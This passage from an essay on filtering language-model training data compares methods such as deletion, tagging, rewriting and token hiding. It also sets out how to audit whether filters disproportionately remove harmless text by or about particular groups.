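| Deleting pages | Withdrawn book | Very low with a word list | Only if someone kept a copy | The whole page |
| Publishing the removed pages | Appendix or restricted collection | Storage and upkeep | Yes, through retraining | The whole page, but only in the first model |
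| Tagging | Usage note | A classifier run over the corpus | It never leaves | None deleted, but the model may avoid wrongly tagged language |
| Adding comments | Preface | A language model writes millions of comments | It never leaves | None deleted, but wrong comments may teach wrong judgements |
| Hiding tokens | Cut passage | A classifier run over every token | Yes, if the developer keeps the original | Wrongly marked words and passages |
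| Rewriting | Altered edition | Up to about a third of a training run | Only if the developer keeps the original | Details, dialect and tone, with a risk of new errors |

These studies can't be used to rank the methods, because each had a different aim. Korbak and colleagues tried to make a model's output less toxic, Rathi and Radford tried to reduce its medical knowledge, and Minder and colleagues tried to improve its moral choices. The largest model in the three studies had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and none of the researchers measured how much writing by or about particular groups each method saved from deletion.

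A developer who now deletes every page containing a listed word has little reason to continue. Storing the removed pages costs almost nothing. The developer could send matches to a classifier, as the biology filter did, which would save many harmless pages, and could tag doubtful pages instead of deleting them. Rewriting makes most sense for scarce text that is too abusive to use unedited.

### Checking who loses text

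All these methods depend on a list or a model to decide which text is objectionable, and its mistakes may mostly affect one group. A developer can check for this before training by collecting harmless pages by or about several groups and running the filter on them. If it flags 120 of 1,000 pages from LGBTQ health sites and 20 of 1,000 from other health sites, the flag rates are 12% and 2%, and the developer can look up which words caused the difference. Each rate has to be calculated from all the pages in the set, whereas the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues counted only flagged sentences.

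People should also read a random sample of the removed pages. With 400 pages, the estimated share of harmless ones will usually be within five percentage points of the true figure, and the reading takes about 13 hours at two minutes a page. Small groups need separate samples. For example, pages classified as African American English made up less than 1% of C4's removals, so a random sample of 400 would probably contain no more than three or four. The developer should also sample pages separately for the most common listed words, to find out which words do more harm than good, and read some of the retained pages to see what the filter missed.

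Reviewers can also weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, as Stranisci and colleagues' annotators did. Their reasons fell into seven kinds on each side. Maini and colleagues propose that every public corpus come with a "data safety report card" showing how much harmful text it contains. That would be useful, but a developer could improve the score by deleting more harmless pages along with the harmful ones, so the card should also report what the filter removed and how much of it was harmless.

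Some of this judgement has to come from the people affected. In the studies described earlier, gender-queer annotators and native speakers of African American English recognised things that classifiers missed. But they were judging existing systems and data, and had no power to change a filter before training.

The rabbis of Mantua, who approved the Basel Talmud, had slightly more influence but little choice. A developer can give a community more say than that by showing it the list and a sample of the removed pages early enough to change both. The developer should also expect disagreement, as there is among gay people over "queer", and record it instead of treating one adviser as speaking for the whole group. None of the studies discussed here tested whether such consultation reduces the amount of harmless text a filter removes.
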